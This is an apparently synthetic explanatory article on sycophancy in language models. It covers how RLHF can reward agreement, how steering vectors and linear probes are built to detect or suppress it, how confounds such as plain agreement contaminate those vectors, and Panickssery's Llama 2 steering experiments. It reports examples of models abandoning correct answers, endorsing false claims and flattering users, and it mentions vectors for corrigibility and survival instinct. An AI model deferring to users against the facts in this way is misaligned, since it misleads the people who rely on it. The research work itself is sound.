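# Sycophancy Steering Vectors and Projection-Based Detection in Language Models

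## Sycophancy and directions in a model's activations

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or its own assessment. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) gives an example in which a user asks GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the model correctly answers China. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", without giving a reason or naming another country. The model apologises, cites United Nations data that supposedly put India first, and answers India again when the user asks for a final answer.

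Since 2023, researchers have looked for signs of sycophancy in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A sycophancy vector is a direction in these activations that researchers find by comparing sycophantic with non-sycophantic text. Adding the vector to the activations changes how readily the model agrees with a user. Researchers also score how far the activations already lie along the vector, hoping that a high score marks an answer driven by the user's approval rather than the merits of the question.

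Three forms of sycophancy are relevant here. Factual sycophancy is endorsing a user's verifiably false claim, often after first giving the correct answer, as in the rice exchange. Opinion sycophancy is adopting a user's stated view on a question with no agreed correct answer, such as the proper size of government. Sycophantic praise is flattering the user excessively, regardless of the quality of their writing. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, illustrate both praise and factual sycophancy with a model that calls the user brilliant and then accepts that 18 − 12 = 5. Papers use these labels differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that others often call this kind of agreement "opinion sycophancy", even though the claim is arithmetic. It is also unsettled whether the forms share one direction. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating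 the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, got different answers for different models.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives some cue about a belief or preference, the response shifts toward the cue, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Agreement and warmth are therefore not sycophantic in themselves, and a model that changes its answer because the user produced good evidence meets only the first two conditions. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the word has historically meant calculated insincerity for gain, which presupposes an agent with something to gain. Sycophancy can be measured in language models without that assumption, by testing whether an answer follows the user's apparent wishes when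 the evidence supports a different one.

### How training on approval can reward it

Developers commonly tune assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a preference model (also called a reward model) learns to predict which response they will favour, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that score well. If people tend to favour responses that agree with the user, the preference model learns to give those responses higher scores, and training rewards the assistant for agreeing.

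In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration of sycophancy. Simulated users introduced themselves as holding a view on politics, philosophy or language research, and the models' multiple-choice answers tended to match it. Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the preference data. They took 15,000 response pairs from a public dataset, had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, and used a regression to find which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also increased that probability.

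They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It ranked a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually ranked the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still ranked the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the experimenters had picked each one as the best of 4,096 samples, so the test was more a stress test than a measure of everyday use.

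Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, put the mechanism into a formula. Let A be 1 when a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 when it corrects it, let r be the reward, and let β be the strength of the optimisation. For small β,

change in the rate of agreement ≈ β · Cov(A, r),

where the covariance runs over responses from the model before tuning. Sycophancy grows on a prompt, in other words, when agreeing responses earn more on average than correcting ones. With public reward models this held for roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tried, which leaves a majority on which the reward favours correction. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a similarly patchy picture in three preference datasets, where the largest margins for validating the user often fall in cases where agreement is appropriate.

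Approval-based training is probably not the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open models at successive stages of training. Every base model, trained only to predict text, already shifted toward a claim that someone made in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer after an objection that gave no reason was mostly absent from base models but appeared in every later version. In one lineage, it was strongest at the supervised fine-tuning stage, before any preference training. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Perez and colleagues as finding that RLHF neither added nor removed agreement with users' opinions, but Baez and colleagues cite the same paper for the view that RLHF can amplify sycophancy.

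### What the text of an answer leaves open

When a model writes "yes, you are right", it may be giving the answer it would have given anyway, or it may be agreeing only because the user spoke first. Vennemeyer and colleagues stress that the two kinds of agreement can look identical. An answer key shows whether the user's claim was false, but not why the model agreed. The model may have agreed with a false claim out of ignorance, so researchers usually keep only questions that it answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. A model that defers to everyone will also agree with users who happen to be right, so correct agreement doesn't prove independent judgement. Matters of opinion have no answer key, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) addresses this difficulty with a questionnaire for human and automated raters.

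The usual behavioural test avoids some of this by comparing answers. The experimenter asks a question neutrally, asks it again with only the user's view added, and checks whether the answer changes. For factual questions, the addition may be "I think the answer is B", or an objection after the model has replied. For opinions, it is the user's description of themselves, and for praise and feedback, it is a remark such as "I wrote this poem". When Sharma and colleagues had users tentatively suggest a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27% (for Llama 2). They also found that assistants judged the same argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it.

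Counting changed answers doesn't show how strongly a user's suggestion influenced a model, because a change also depends on how firmly the model held its original answer. Yao and colleagues measure the two separately. They define the gap as the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push as the amount by which the suggestion shrinks the gap. The answer can flip to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. For example, if a model gives its own answer probability 0.6 and the suggested one 0.2, the gap is ln 3, about 1.1, and a push of 2 overturns the answer. If the probabilities are 0.96 and 0.01, the gap is about 4.6 and the same push leaves the answer unchanged. Not all of the push is deference. On one standard benchmark, the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, produced between half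 and all of the shift that a professor's endorsement produced.

A more basic doubt is whether approval drives these answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that factual sycophancy is the ordinary and mostly useful process of revising an answer in light of new information, but with too much weight given to the user's word. They gave four frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic a false claim and varied its source. The models adopted the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. They then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim moved the answers by about the same amount in both conditions. They checked separately that the models understood who would see the answer.

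This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the model tailors each answer to whoever is watching. It is weaker evidence about training, since a habit of agreeing that was rewarded with approval during training could persist when there is no approval to gain. It also complicates detection, because a score might predict sycophantic answers well by tracking how much weight the model gives to a claim in the prompt, without tracking anything specific to approval.

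### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list that the model computes for one token at one layer.

In a transformer, the design behind all the models discussed here, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes an output and adds it on. The running total at each token is the residual stream, an idea that teaching notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, trace to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer makes two additions to the residual stream h:

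h → h + attention(h), and then h → h + MLP(h).

The attention part has several attention heads, each of which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately. When the model begins its second answer about rice, attention heads may already have carried information from the user's "Are you sure?" into the activation from which the model predicts the next word.

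A model with 32 layers that writes a 100-token answer has 3,200 points in the residual stream where researchers could look for sycophancy, and more if they look inside individual attention heads. Vennemeyer and colleagues take the activation at the end of a sentence, while Baez and colleagues take it at the token that closes the model's turn. Any result about a direction depends partly on where the activations were taken.

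The search for a sycophancy direction rests on the linear representation hypothesis. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts older evidence from word vectors, where "men" minus "women" is close to "king" minus "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender in both pairs. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formal version in which an activation is a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

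The idea that models represent concepts as linear directions remains a hypothesis, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". In a weaker version, some direction merely separates examples of a concept from non-examples. In a stronger version, the model also uses that direction to produce the behaviour. The weaker version could be true of sycophancy without the stronger one, or sycophancy could be spread over several directions that change with the topic. Vennemeyer and colleagues say that their results do not require linear features to be the only or the fundamental way a model represents these behaviours.

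### Reading and steering

Let v be a direction of length 1 and h an activation. Researchers do two things with v. They read by taking the projection, the dot product of the two:

s = h · v.

They steer by adding a multiple of v and letting the model continue from the altered activation:

h′ = h + αv.

The number α is the steering coefficient. If v is a sycophancy direction, a positive α pushes the model toward sycophancy and a negative α pushes it away.

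Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is h = (2, 1, 5). The projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. Steering with α = −3 gives h′ = (2 − 1.8, 1 − 2.4, 5) = (0.2, −1.4, 5), whose projection is 0.12 − 1.12 = −1. The projection falls by exactly 3 because v has length 1. The third number in h doesn't change or affect the projection, because the third number in v is 0.

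A sycophancy direction can mislead if it overlaps with the direction for honest agreement. In the same example, suppose honest agreement lies along u = (0, 1, 0), so that u · v = 0.8. If the model agrees honestly and its activation moves two units along u, to (2, 3, 5), the sycophancy score rises from 2 to 3.6 although the model has not been sycophantic. The overlap also affects steering. The push of −3 along v moved the activation by −2.4 along u, so it would suppress honest agreement too. Specificity is the degree to which a direction tracks or changes sycophancy without tracking or changing honest agreement.

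Coefficients from different papers can't be compared directly. Vennemeyer and colleagues multiply a raw difference of averages, which need not have length 1. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, normalize the direction to length 1 and then apply a further scale factor, so an α of 4 in one paper may push the model harder than an α of 10 in the other.

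Another way to obtain a direction is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts a label from activations. Genadi and colleagues use the form p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the activation, σ converts the result into a probability, and the learned weights w are the direction. When each activation has more numbers than there are training examples, a probe can nearly always fit its training labels, even random ones, so only its performance on held-out examples is informative.

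Researchers usually evaluate a score or probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUROC depends heavily on the choice of negatives. If the positives are sycophantic answers and the negatives all contradict the user, a detector of plain agreement can reach an AUROC near 1. The same detector may do no better than chance when the negatives are honest agreement.

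## How a sycophancy vector is built and what it can pick up

The meaning of a sycophancy direction depends on which texts researchers count as sycophantic and which as the opposite, and on the token and layer from which they take the activations, because the arithmetic that produces the direction is not specific to sycophancy. Most papers use one of four methods: contrastive activation addition, reading vectors, persona vectors or the weights of a linear probe.

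### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA). For sycophancy they took questions on politics and language research from the evaluation sets of Perez and colleagues. Each offers two options, (A) and (B), one of which matches the view that the user has stated. The experimenters make two copies of the question, attach "(A)" to one and "(B)" to the other, and run the model on both. They record the residual stream at the answer letter. If p is the question, c⁺ the letter that agrees with the user, c⁻ the other letter, and a_L the activation at layer L, the vector is the mean difference

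v_L = (1/N) Σ [a_L(p, c⁺) − a_L(p, c⁻)],

where the sum runs over N questions. For sycophancy N was 1,000.

The two copies are identical up to the letter, and attention heads bring in information only from earlier tokens, so the copies' activations can first differ at the letter. An earlier method, activation addition, used a single pair of prompts. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise from any one question.

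The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two class averages. Pairing ensures that the same questions appear in both classes, so their content cancels and doesn't dominate the result. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) put a model through about 950 social situations under three sycophantic personas and a neutral one. Activations for the same situation under different personas had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The persona's effect was much smaller than the part the activations shared, and it became usable only after subtracting the neutral activation for the same situation.

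One unwanted difference survives pairing, which is the letter itself. Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by whether the text ended in A or B. They looked for a second separation, by behaviour, and found that it emerged about a third of the way through the layers. The size of the letter's contribution is easy to work out. If the sycophantic option is (A) in a fraction q of the questions, the part of the vector due to the letter is

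(2q − 1) × (average effect of "A" − average effect of "B").

If the agreeing option is (A) in 60% of the questions (q = 0.6), a fifth of the difference between the letters remains in the "sycophancy" vector, and none remains at q = 0.5. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) therefore used 450 questions in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, with (A) as the agreeing option in exactly half of them.

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removes the difference in answer letter in another way. Both texts end in "Answer: (A)", but the options are rearranged so that (A) is the user's suggestion in one text and the model's own unbiased answer in the other. This means the prompts are no longer identical.

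### Reading vectors and principal component analysis

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) build a "reading vector" from contrasting prompts. To find a direction for honesty, they tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world. They follow both instructions with the same statement and record activations at each of its tokens. For a concept such as happiness, they instead ask the model how much happiness a scenario contains and record activations at the last token before the model would answer. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. A sycophancy vector needs only a different contrast, such as an instruction to flatter versus an instruction to be candid.

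They then subtract one activation in each pair from the other, rescale each difference to a standard length and apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. This direction is the reading vector. PCA does not determine which way the vector should point, so they use labelled examples to set its sign.

The order of subtraction can change which direction PCA returns, because PCA ordinarily begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1), both computed as sycophantic minus honest. Their average is (4, 0). Subtracting it removes the large shift that both pairs share and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA returns the second axis. If the researcher reverses the second subtraction, the inputs are (4, 1) and (−4, 1), the average is (0, 1), and PCA returns the first axis. Zou and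 colleagues alternate the signs in this way when they contrast two instructions.

Chen and colleagues subtract in a fixed order, remove the average difference, which CAA would have used as its whole vector, and keep the leading 100 to 150 components. These components form a subspace that describes how pairs vary around the common shift. They steer by rescaling the activation within this subspace rather than by pushing it toward sycophancy, and they still report an effect on behaviour. Two methods described as extracting sycophancy by PCA may therefore be extracting different things.

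### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (2025) replaced the multiple-choice letter with whole responses. The researcher writes system prompts, which are standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation. Some tell the model to show a trait and others tell it to show the opposite. The model answers the same questions under both. For each response y of T tokens, the researcher averages the activations over the response,

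r_L(y) = (1/T) Σ h_L(t),

and the persona vector is the average of r_L over the trait-showing responses minus its average over the others. This is again a mean difference, though each response contributes the average of many tokens.

For example, *Persona Matters* (2026), which applies the method to traits relevant to education, uses five wordings of each instruction and 20 questions. It computes three versions of each vector, from the average over the prompt, the average over the response and the final prompt token, and uses the response average in its experiments. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) built two sycophancy directions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the original persona-vector instructions, one from the response average at layer 20 and the other from the last prompt position at layer 15.

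A direction computed at the end of the prompt can reflect only the instruction, the question and whatever the model has already computed about its reply, because the model hasn't written anything yet. A direction computed from the average over the response also reflects the reply's vocabulary, warmth and length.

The vector also depends on which instruction is used as the opposite of sycophancy. If that instruction produces blunt answers, the vector points away from bluntness as well as toward sycophancy, and a polite correction will score higher than a curt one. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses no explicit opposite for its role-based vectors. It subtracts the model's activations as its ordinary assistant from its activations in a role, so the comparison is with the model's default style.

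### The weights of a probe

Training a linear probe requires only activations and labels, and the probe's weights w give the direction. The labeled examples can be forced answer letters, instructed responses, or answers the model gave without any instruction about sycophancy.

A probe trained on the same data as a mean difference usually gives a different direction, because it also takes account of how much the activations vary within each class. In the textbook case, where both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, the ideal weights are

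w ∝ C⁻¹(m⁺ − m⁻),

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the class averages and C is the covariance matrix, which records the spread. Multiplying by C⁻¹ lowers the weight on features that vary widely within a class and raises it on features that hardly vary. That improves classification. It also means that a probe can rely on a minor but very regular cue, such as a stock phrase that happens to open most of the sycophantic answers.

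Zou and colleagues compared several ways to find a direction for how pleasant a scenario is, using a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Logistic regression classified scenarios most accurately, but adding its direction to the activations barely changed what the model wrote. The mean difference did best overall across tests of classification, steering and how much accuracy fell when the direction was removed. This ranking may not hold for sycophancy, since the comparison used a different concept. Still, the logistic regression result is a good reason not to infer from a probe's accuracy that the model uses the probe's direction.

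### Token, layer and scale

| Recipe | Texts compared | Activation used | Usual basis for choosing a layer | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | The same question with either answer letter attached | Answer letter | Largest steering effect | Raw average, or length 1 |
| Reading vector | The same text after contrasting prompts | Last prompt token, or each response token | Accuracy on a small validation set | Each difference rescaled before PCA |
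| Persona vector | The model's responses under opposing instructions | Average over the response | Largest steering effect | Raw average, or length 1 |
| Probe weights | Any labelled examples | Any chosen token | Accuracy on held-out examples | Depends on training, so usually rescaled to length 1 |

A user's suggestion apparently affects a model's activations far more at some token positions than at others. Zou and colleagues extracted a truthfulness direction from ordinary prompts and then used it on prompts in which the user suggested an answer. With the smallest Llama 2 chat model, the suggestions lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 53.9% to 37.9% when activations came from the last token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% when they came from a token inside the word "truthfulness" in the researchers' question. On this evidence, the last token is a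 poor choice for measuring what the model represents as true, but it might be preferable for detecting the user's influence.

Layer choices vary just as much. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) uses layer 8 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Yang and colleagues chose layer 12 for Tülu 3, which was trained from the Llama 3.1 model of the same size, and Chen and colleagues chose layer 25 for Llama 3.1 itself. These models are closely related, so the differences probably have more to do with method. The "best layer" in a paper is the best of the layers tried, by one criterion. Buchan tried only layers 8, 16 and 24, and took activations just before the model's reply. Chen and colleagues tried only layers 20 to 27, and picked the one whose components best separated their two sets of prompts.

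Panickssery and colleagues added and subtracted the vector at every layer and kept the layer where this changed multiple-choice answers most, which was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They did not scale the vectors from different layers to the same length. The residual stream generally grows as it passes through a model, so a multiplier of 1 can be a larger push at a later layer. They acknowledge that this may have skewed the choice of layer.

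The procedure of Yang and colleagues is more careful. They rescale the vector to length 1 and measure σ_L, the standard deviation of the projections in their contrast set. They then steer with

h′ = h + α σ_L v̂_L, for α from −3 to 3,

so that α counts standard deviations and means roughly the same thing at every layer. On 300 held-out questions they compute the probability of the sycophantic letter relative to the two valid letters combined. They discard any setting that cuts the total probability of the valid letters to less than half its normal value, since a push that large may simply have broken the model. The layer with the widest range between the strongest upward and downward effects wins. Suppose the sycophantic answer normally has probability 0.8 and steering can move it up to 0.95 or down to 0.5. In log-odds these are 1.39, 2.94 and 0, so the layer's range is 2.94.

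Choosing the layer where a direction changes answers most is sensible for steering, but it may not suit detection, because a different layer may better distinguish deference from sincere agreement. Choosing the layer by classification accuracy doesn't solve this problem if every negative example in the validation set contradicts the user.

Differences of scale are mostly a matter of bookkeeping, but large ones. With CAA vectors of length 1, *Playing Devil's Advocate* uses a coefficient of −2000 on a Gemma model and −200 on a Qwen model. For scoring text, Yang and colleagues subtract the average activation μ before they project:

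s = (h̄ − μ) · v̂.

Since μ · v̂ is the same for every text, this shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their ranking or the AUROC. Dividing by the activation's norm, as cosine similarity does, can change the ranking. They avoid it because it would favour short texts with small activations, whatever their content. Their h̄ averages all the scored tokens of a text, but the direction comes from a single answer letter, so the score assumes that the direction means the same thing in running prose as it does at that letter.

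### Forced answers and instructed answers

CAA builds the vector from activations on two copies of each question, one ending in (A) and the other in (B). Both copies count equally, whichever answer the model would have picked. To check whether the attached letter brings about the behaviour, Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after it. In one question, a Sikh user called Harjit asks whether the assistant sees the teachings of his scripture as essential to spiritual fulfilment or as one route among others. With the letter for the first option attached, Llama 2 continued, "As a Sikh, I completely agree". With the second, it explained that there are many spiritual paths.

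So the letter affects which side the model goes on to argue for, and the activation there plausibly carries some information about siding with the user. But the same activation may not arise when a model reaches a sycophantic answer by itself, because the computation at the letter may have more to do with justifying an answer already given than with choosing one.

Persona vectors use text that the model wrote while following instructions. Both classes follow an instruction, so instruction-following in general should largely cancel, but the particular instruction does not. The system prompt remains in the context, and attention heads can carry it to every token of the response, so part of the vector may represent the instruction to please. A model that flatters on request may also exaggerate. The sycophancy that causes trouble in practice usually occurs without anyone requesting it, and neither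 CAA nor the persona-vector method samples that kind.

A researcher could instead state a user's opinion, let the model reply freely, and sort the activations by whether it agreed. Buchan does roughly this, using the activation from just before a yes-or-no answer. The behaviour is more natural than with forced or instructed answers, but those methods keep the questions the same in both classes, and this one doesn't. Buchan's model agreed with people who preferred tea and with people who preferred coffee, but almost never agreed that the Earth is flat. The agreeing class therefore contains more matters of taste and the disagreeing class more plain falsehoods, and the vector can pick up that difference in topic.

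### Why a mean difference contains everything that differs

Suppose again that an activation is a sum of concept vectors, and let each be a feature's direction u_k times the degree f_k to which the feature is present:

h = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + noise.

Averaging keeps sums intact, so the mean difference between a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic class is

v = (f̄₁⁺ − f̄₁⁻)u₁ + (f̄₂⁺ − f̄₂⁻)u₂ + … + leftover noise,

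where f̄⁺ and f̄⁻ are a feature's averages in the two classes. A feature drops out only if its averages are equal. Every other feature enters in proportion to how much it differs, whether or not it has anything to do with sycophancy. More examples shrink the leftover noise but leave the rest of the formula as it was, so a vector from a million pairs would contain the same unwanted features as one from a thousand, only more precisely estimated.

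In every CAA question, the sycophantic answer endorses the user's view and the other answer does not. Agreement therefore differs between the two classes as completely as sycophancy does, and balancing answer letters or topics cannot remove that difference. Buchan notes that a direction built from agreeing and disagreeing activations will "by construction" encode some component of agreement, and found that steering with it also reduced agreement with true statements. The usual recipe thus tends to produce the overlap between sycophancy and honest agreement that the earlier numerical example assumed.

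Repeating the extraction on similar data cannot reveal whether a vector has picked up a confound. Yang and colleagues built a second vector from 300 questions used by Panickssery and colleagues, none of which were in their own set, and the two vectors had cosine similarities between 0.89 and 0.96. This shows that the extraction method is stable, but both sets have the same format and would share its confounds. The training data that scored highest on such a vector tended to include words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun". The vector could therefore be picking up general pleasantness, although pleasant text may also be more sycophantic on average.

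An invented example with two features shows what follows for detection. Let the first number be how affirming an answer is and the second how far it defers to the user. Sycophantic answers average (3, 1) and honest corrections average (−1, −1). The mean difference is (4, 2), whose length is √20, or about 4.47, so the unit direction is

v̂ ≈ (0.894, 0.447).

The sycophantic average scores 3 × 0.894 + 1 × 0.447 ≈ 3.13, and the average correction scores −1.34. A threshold halfway between them, at about 0.89, separates the two perfectly. But four fifths of the gap in scores comes from the affirming feature.

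In a sincere agreement, the user is right and the model says so without deferring. Its activation is (3, −1) and its score is 2.24, well above the threshold, so the detector wrongly flags it. The detector can also miss sycophancy. If a user says "It isn't seven, is it?" and the model gives in with a "no", the answer might lie at (−1, 1), because it defers without affirming. It scores −0.45, so the detector doesn't flag it.

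Raising the threshold to 2.7 would classify the sincere agreement correctly here, but only because the example treats each kind of answer as a single point. If answers of each kind instead scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the same vector has an AUROC of about 0.999 for separating sycophancy from honest correction and about 0.74 for separating it from sincere agreement.

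A probe might do better or worse on the same two classes, depending on how much each feature varies within each class. If affirmation has variance 4 and deference has variance 0.25, the textbook formula gives them weights proportional to (1, 8), and the sincere agreement falls on the correct side of the midpoint. If the variances are reversed, the weights are proportional to (32, 1), and the probe hardly measures deference. Both features predict the labels, so the labels don't favour the better outcome.

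Changing the comparison is the more reliable remedy. Contrasting sycophantic agreement at (3, 1) with sincere agreement at (3, −1) gives a difference of (0, 2) and a unit direction of (0, 1). Affirmation cancels because both classes contain the same amount of it. The sycophantic answer and the deferring "no" now score 1, while the sincere agreement and the honest correction score −1, so a threshold of 0 classifies all four correctly. With the same scatter as before, the AUROC against sincere agreement rises from 0.74 to about 0.92.

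In real data, it is hard to find examples of sincere agreement that differ from the sycophantic ones only in deference. Researchers usually sort examples by whether the model agreed with a true claim (sincere) or a false one (sycophantic), so the classes also differ in truth. If the example gets a third number, 1 for a false claim and −1 for a true one, the contrast is between (3, 1, 1) for sycophantic agreement and (3, −1, −1) for sincere agreement. The new direction weights deference and falsehood equally. A model that agrees with a false claim out of ignorance, at (3, −1, 1), scores exactly 0, which is the threshold. Researchers usually drop questions that the model gets wrong unprompted. This removes most such cases from the data, but the direction still includes falsehood.

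## Steering Llama 2 with a sycophancy vector

In 2023, Nina Panickssery, then publishing as Nina Rimsky, produced the first evidence that a sycophancy vector changes what a model writes, using Meta's newly released Llama 2 models. She posted her early results on LessWrong and then worked with five colleagues on the paper that introduced contrastive activation addition. The models had 7 or 13 billion parameters and are now far behind the best available, but the experiments still matter because much of the later work on sycophancy vectors adapts their method.

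### The forum experiments

Panickssery began with the 7-billion-parameter base model. She computed the mean difference in last-token activations across 5,000 contrast pairs from the sycophancy datasets of Perez and colleagues. In one question, a doctoral student at MIT complains that private firms have too much influence over language research and asks whether the model agrees. She tried layers 28, 29 and 30 of the model's 32 and took her main vector from layer 29.

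She then tried the vector on TruthfulQA, which tests models on common misconceptions. Adding the vector made the answers less accurate, and subtracting it made them more accurate. For example, with the vector added, the model said a penny dropped from the top of the Empire State Building would kill you if it hit you. With the vector subtracted, it said you would be fine.

The vector came from opinion questions but also changed answers about facts, so Panickssery proposed that opinion sycophancy and dishonesty share a direction. A model might represent one main account of the facts and how particular people's beliefs differ from it. Siding with a conservative user and repeating a superstition would then both involve moving from the model's own account toward what some person believes. If the model instead represented many separate sets of beliefs, with none marked as the most accurate, there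 would be no obvious reason for a vector built from political opinions to change an answer about pennies.

Her result fits this hypothesis, but also others. TruthfulQA questions don't state a user's belief, so the model has nobody to defer to. With the vector added, several answers began "The answer is, of course" and went on to give the popular answer, while the corresponding answers with it subtracted were more hesitant. A vector that made the model more confident, or more conventional, could have had the same effect. Panickssery also tried questions from simulated users who described themselves first, which test sycophancy much more directly, and the effect was weaker than on TruthfulQA.

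One reader suggested that the vector might only control how much the model uses the earlier part of the conversation. The question always came last, after the user's description of themselves, so a model that ignored everything before the last 10 or 20 tokens would look less sycophantic. Panickssery thought this unlikely. She had decoded activations from unsteered text directly into words and taken the dot product of each activation with the vector. The product was strongly negative for activations that decoded to words such as "truth" and "honesty", and strongly positive for words such as "sycophancy" and "agree". The steered model was also more likely to say it would rather sound good than be correct.

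Her reply and the TruthfulQA result are both good answers to the claim that the vector only reduces the use of context, since the TruthfulQA questions have little earlier context to ignore. Neither shows that context plays no part. In every question used to build the vector, the sycophantic answer is the one that fits the user's self-description. The sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers therefore differ in how well they match the earlier text, and the vector includes this difference because it is the mean difference between the two classes.

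*Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering* (Panickssery, 2023) describes a second round of experiments, this time on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had tuned with human feedback. Panickssery built vectors at layers 21 to 28, scaled them to length 1 and typically steered with coefficients of up to 50 in either direction. With the vector added, the model was generally more agreeable, more likely to agree with the user's opinion instead of declining to give one, and more likely to confirm a misconception. It called a user's proposal to eat only dessert at every meal "a great idea". With the vector subtracted, it politely disagreed and recommended a balanced diet.

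She also asked the chat model 200 TruthfulQA questions and had Claude 2 and GPT-4 grade each answer from 0 to 100 against a reference answer. Claude 2 gave lower marks on average, but both graders' marks fell as the coefficient rose. When she added the vector at layer 24, the model claimed that a tortoise is generally faster than a hare.

Some of Panickssery's examples suggest that the vector affected agreement itself, or the willingness to hold any opinion. When an environmental scientist asked about investing in renewable energy, the model with the vector subtracted replied that it could not provide personal opinions, which is less agreeable but not more accurate. Panickssery also found that subtracting the vector occasionally caused factual errors because it made the model more disagreeable. In her example, the model with the vector subtracted answered "no" when asked whether all positive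 numbers are positive. The unsteered model also got this wrong, so the example doesn't show that subtracting the vector caused the error. Adding the vector produced the correct answer, because that answer happened to be "yes".

She found the same tendency in *Understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets* (2023), where steering with the vector made the model more likely to agree with neutral statements and to pick option A over option B in neutral choices. An imbalance between A and B in the training questions would produce this kind of letter preference.

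A commenter asked where the posts showed a reduction in sycophancy, since most of the results had no unsteered comparison. Panickssery responded with a sweep over layers 13 to 30 of the chat model that included an unsteered comparison. Subtracting the vector had much less effect than adding it, and steering at layers 28 to 30 had no effect on the questions in this sweep. Her first results came from the same layers, but in the base model and mostly on a different test.

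Panickssery inferred from the ease of steering that the model has something like a decision node, a high-level variable that sets the priority between sounding good to the user and describing reality honestly. She thought the model computes this variable over several layers, since steering worked at several. The experiments don't establish that such a node exists, because a large enough push toward agreeable words would make the model more agreeable even without one.

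### Multiple-choice results

In the CAA paper, Panickssery and colleagues tested the method more systematically, on seven behaviours in Llama 2 chat models: sycophancy, hallucination, refusal, corrigibility (willingness to let people correct or change the model), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and a tendency to side with other AI systems. For each behaviour, they tested the vector on 50 questions that they had not used to build it. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

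The best layer was much earlier than in the forum experiments. In the first version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects at layers 15 to 17 in both models. In the final version, published at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, they chose layer 13 for the smaller model. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the effect on sycophancy shrank steadily toward the later layers.

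The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, with the vector subtracted, absent and added.

| Behaviour | Model | Coefficient −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 7B | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Corrigibility | 7B | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Corrigibility | 13B | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

The corrigibility vector raises the corrigibility score when added and lowers it when subtracted. The sycophancy vector lowers the sycophancy score in both cases. The drop from adding it is 0.03 on 50 questions, which is probably too small to interpret, but the 7-billion-parameter model shows a larger drop when the vector is added. Neither score was near the maximum of 1, so a ceiling effect can't explain why adding the vector failed to raise it.

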